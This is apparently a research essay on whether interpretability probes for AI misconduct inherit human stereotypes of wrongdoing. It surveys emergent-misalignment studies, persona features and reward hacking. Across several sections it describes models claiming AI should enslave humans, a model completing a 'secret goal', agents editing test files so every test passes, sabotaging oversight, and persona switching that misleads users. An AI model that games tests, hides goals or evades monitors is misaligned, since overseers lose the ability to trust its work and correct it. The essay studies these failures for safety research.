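Reviewers can fail to recognize a problem when they read about it, and the quantity of text makes this more likely. Explaining each token of a 10,000-token agent run in 150 words produces 1.5 million words. A developer will have to search that text for particular words or use another model to filter it, and both methods require the developer to specify what to look for. Reviewers might miss the problem even if the explanation is perfect. "The model is joining the user's input directly to the database command" accurately describes the vulnerable code from Anthropic's sleeper agent, but a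 reviewer who had never heard of SQL injection would not see anything wrong.

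## Whether the model's own concept of wrongdoing comes from human writing

Even if a probe finds the model's own concept of misconduct, as the optimistic view requires, the model learned that concept from text written mostly by people. The probe might therefore detect misconduct that its makers never thought of, but miss misconduct that no writer has described.

### What insecure code taught a model

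Much of the evidence for a human origin comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. They asked the trained model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

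Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. The result for requested insecure code may not hold for every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% after the plain one.

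The insecure code doesn't mention enslaving anyone, so the model must have already linked such code with enslaving people. Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a Qwen model that had never been trained as an assistant, so the link doesn't depend on what developers teach assistants about good conduct. However, that model answered everything with code, so its misaligned answers were hard to tell from more insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers were afterwards.

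### A shared direction and a cast of villains

If different kinds of bad training strengthen the same concept, the resulting models should have something in common, and Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. Betley and colleagues write that Soligo's group identified a "misalignment direction" in the activations, and that removing it suppresses the misaligned behaviour. Nadaf found that independently trained misaligned versions of one Qwen model shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance.

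Nadaf also looked for the concept before any harmful training. The unaltered model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small group of directions for each of four subjects, and these groups overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing these directions from the activations throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing.

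However, the model then failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have stayed aligned because it had learned little from the data. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, and does not settle where they came from.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what the concept contains. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 1,000 features that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. They added each feature to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned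 models behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

The researchers selected these features by their effects and only afterwards read the texts that activate them, so they didn't choose the features for their connection to villains. But their grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. The search would have missed any feature that produced misconduct the grader couldn't recognise.

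Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of similar features in four open models. The models' developers haven't published their training data, so the researchers used a million web documents as a substitute. The documents that activated the features most were about villains, domination and harmful agency. Training a model on those documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

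This weakens the simplest version of the argument, that reading about villains is enough to make a model behave like one. It doesn't rule out that the model's concept of wrongdoing comes from human writing, because a short round of fine-tuning is very different from pretraining on a large body of text. A model may learn what a villain is from stories, but start acting like one only after training on examples in which the assistant itself behaves badly.

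### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for most of this. It proposes that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, an example of the Assistant writing insecure code is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

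Suppose the model's predictions start from a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a security flaw into half of its answers, and an honest one into 1%. One insecure answer raises the chance of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the chance stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this idea, in which training only updates such probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

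In one example from Marks and colleagues, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeovers, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training Claude as an assistant would have encouraged that goal. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues that tests the influence of text more directly. Giving more weight to descriptions of malign AI behaviour during the first stage of training made the finished assistant behave worse, while doing the same with benign descriptions made it behave better.

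Marks and colleagues see this as encouraging for probes. They expect dangerous conduct to come from familiar traits such as paranoia or resentment, and the model to represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deception by people in its training text. If they are right, that would support the pointing argument's doubtful premise that human-written texts activate the same marker as real defection.

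But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the features models keep from their first stage of training may also be the easiest to interpret. If so, researchers may find mostly human concepts because those are the ones they can recognise.

### An agent that edits its own tests

Suppose a coding agent gets a score for the number of tests its program passes, and it edits the test file so that every test passes.

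A concept of wrongdoing learned from human writing could easily cover this. People have written about students who change their own grades and managers who falsify accounts. Words also often come to cover cases that nobody had in mind at first, as "theft" now covers stolen passwords. The model's concept of wrongdoing seems broad too, since in emergent misalignment it connects insecure code with enslaving humanity. But people already condemn both, so this doesn't show that the concept would cover an act nobody has described.

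Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more prone to deception and to sabotaging oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active. They had found that feature using models trained on bad advice, so it carried over to misconduct that their main test missed.

That result is encouraging, but it doesn't yet provide a way to detect tampering. The feature was more active in the trained model than in the original, while a defection probe has to judge a single action by a single model. People have also written a great deal about cheating on tests, so this was a familiar kind of misconduct.

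Reinforcement learning could also produce the tampering without any concept of cheating. Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained from scratch have reached superhuman strength at Go without learning from human games. Those networks had no characters to draw on, so they did not learn to pursue victory from human writing. If editing the test file raises the score often enough, an agent could learn to do it as just another step in finishing a task.

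Training could even produce a model that cheats by switching between familiar characters, none of whom is trying to cheat. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to keep users engaged and learns to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, although none of the characters has that aim. Similarly, a model trained on test scores might learn to switch to an engineer character when the tests are hard, one who sincerely believes that failing tests are faulty and should be rewritten. A probe for cheating might miss this, because the fault would lie in when the model switches to the engineer and not in anything the engineer intends.

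They describe a similar case for lying. A model simulates Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training teaches the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model could either make Alice lie or let Bob answer. If Bob answers, no character has lied, because he doesn't know about those Olympics, but the user still gets a false impression of what the model knows.

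It is unclear how often this happens. Marks and colleagues say that personas didn't seem to become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the later stages of training. They still expect much larger amounts of such training to leave more room for goals that don't belong to any persona. One study they cite found that under 1% of features were new after the later training, but that percentage is a poor measure of how much the new features matter, since even one could control whether the agent edits its tests.

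A probe's ability to detect an act depends less on whether anyone has described that act than on whether the agent connects it with acts that people have described. Suppose the agent finds that an odd phrase in its code comments makes the model grading its work give higher scores. Probably nobody has ever condemned that phrase. A probe could still detect the trick if the agent represents the phrase as a way to fool the grader, because the existing concept of deception then applies. If the agent represents the phrase only as part of good code, there may be nothing for the probe to detect.

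### Misconduct the model doesn't regard as wrong

The engineer who rewrites tests in good faith is an invented case, but Anthropic has raised a related possibility about models it trained. In November 2025, its researchers published a study of reward hacking in production training, the kind used for models Anthropic releases. Some of the models misbehaved in some contexts and appeared aligned in others. The researchers warned that attempts to draw out these models' hidden knowledge may fail "because models may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment" (quoted in Haralambiev, 2026, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*).

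Anthropic's researchers called this less concerning, since a model that misbehaves only in some contexts has no consistent harmful aim. That is a fair point about long-term plots, which would require the same aim across contexts, but it is less reassuring about single acts. An agent that edits its tests while coding, but would sincerely condemn this in conversation, still delivers broken software. Asking it about its conduct in an ordinary chat wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would a probe that runs only in such chats. Haralambiev argues more generally that probes can catch models that know they are doing harm but miss models that believe the harm is right.

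Human writing may help here, because it includes many accounts of people who did terrible things with a clear conscience, along with other people's judgements of them. A model trained on accounts of inquisitors may represent an act as something others would condemn, even when the character it is playing approves. A probe for "others would condemn this" could then detect wrongdoing by an agent that sincerely believes it is doing right, which a probe for guilt or concealment would miss. The studies of persona features don't show whether models represent others' condemnation separately from the character's own approval. Those features respond mostly to openly malicious or mocking characters, which suggests that they would be poor at detecting wrongdoing by a polite agent with good intentions.

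A probe that doesn't depend on its authors' examples can therefore still share the stereotypes in the text the model learned from. Developers can rewrite the probe's training set of a few hundred examples, but changing the stereotypes would mean changing the model's own training text. Adding a language model as a text monitor may not help much, because it has learned from much the same text and may overlook the same acts.

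Developers could test for this weakness by collecting harmful acts that they can confirm by their effects, such as edits to a test file that hidden tests expose. They would describe each act to the monitored model in a separate conversation and ask whether it was wrong. If the probe flagged most of the acts the model called wrong but few of the others, it would probably have inherited the model's blind spots.
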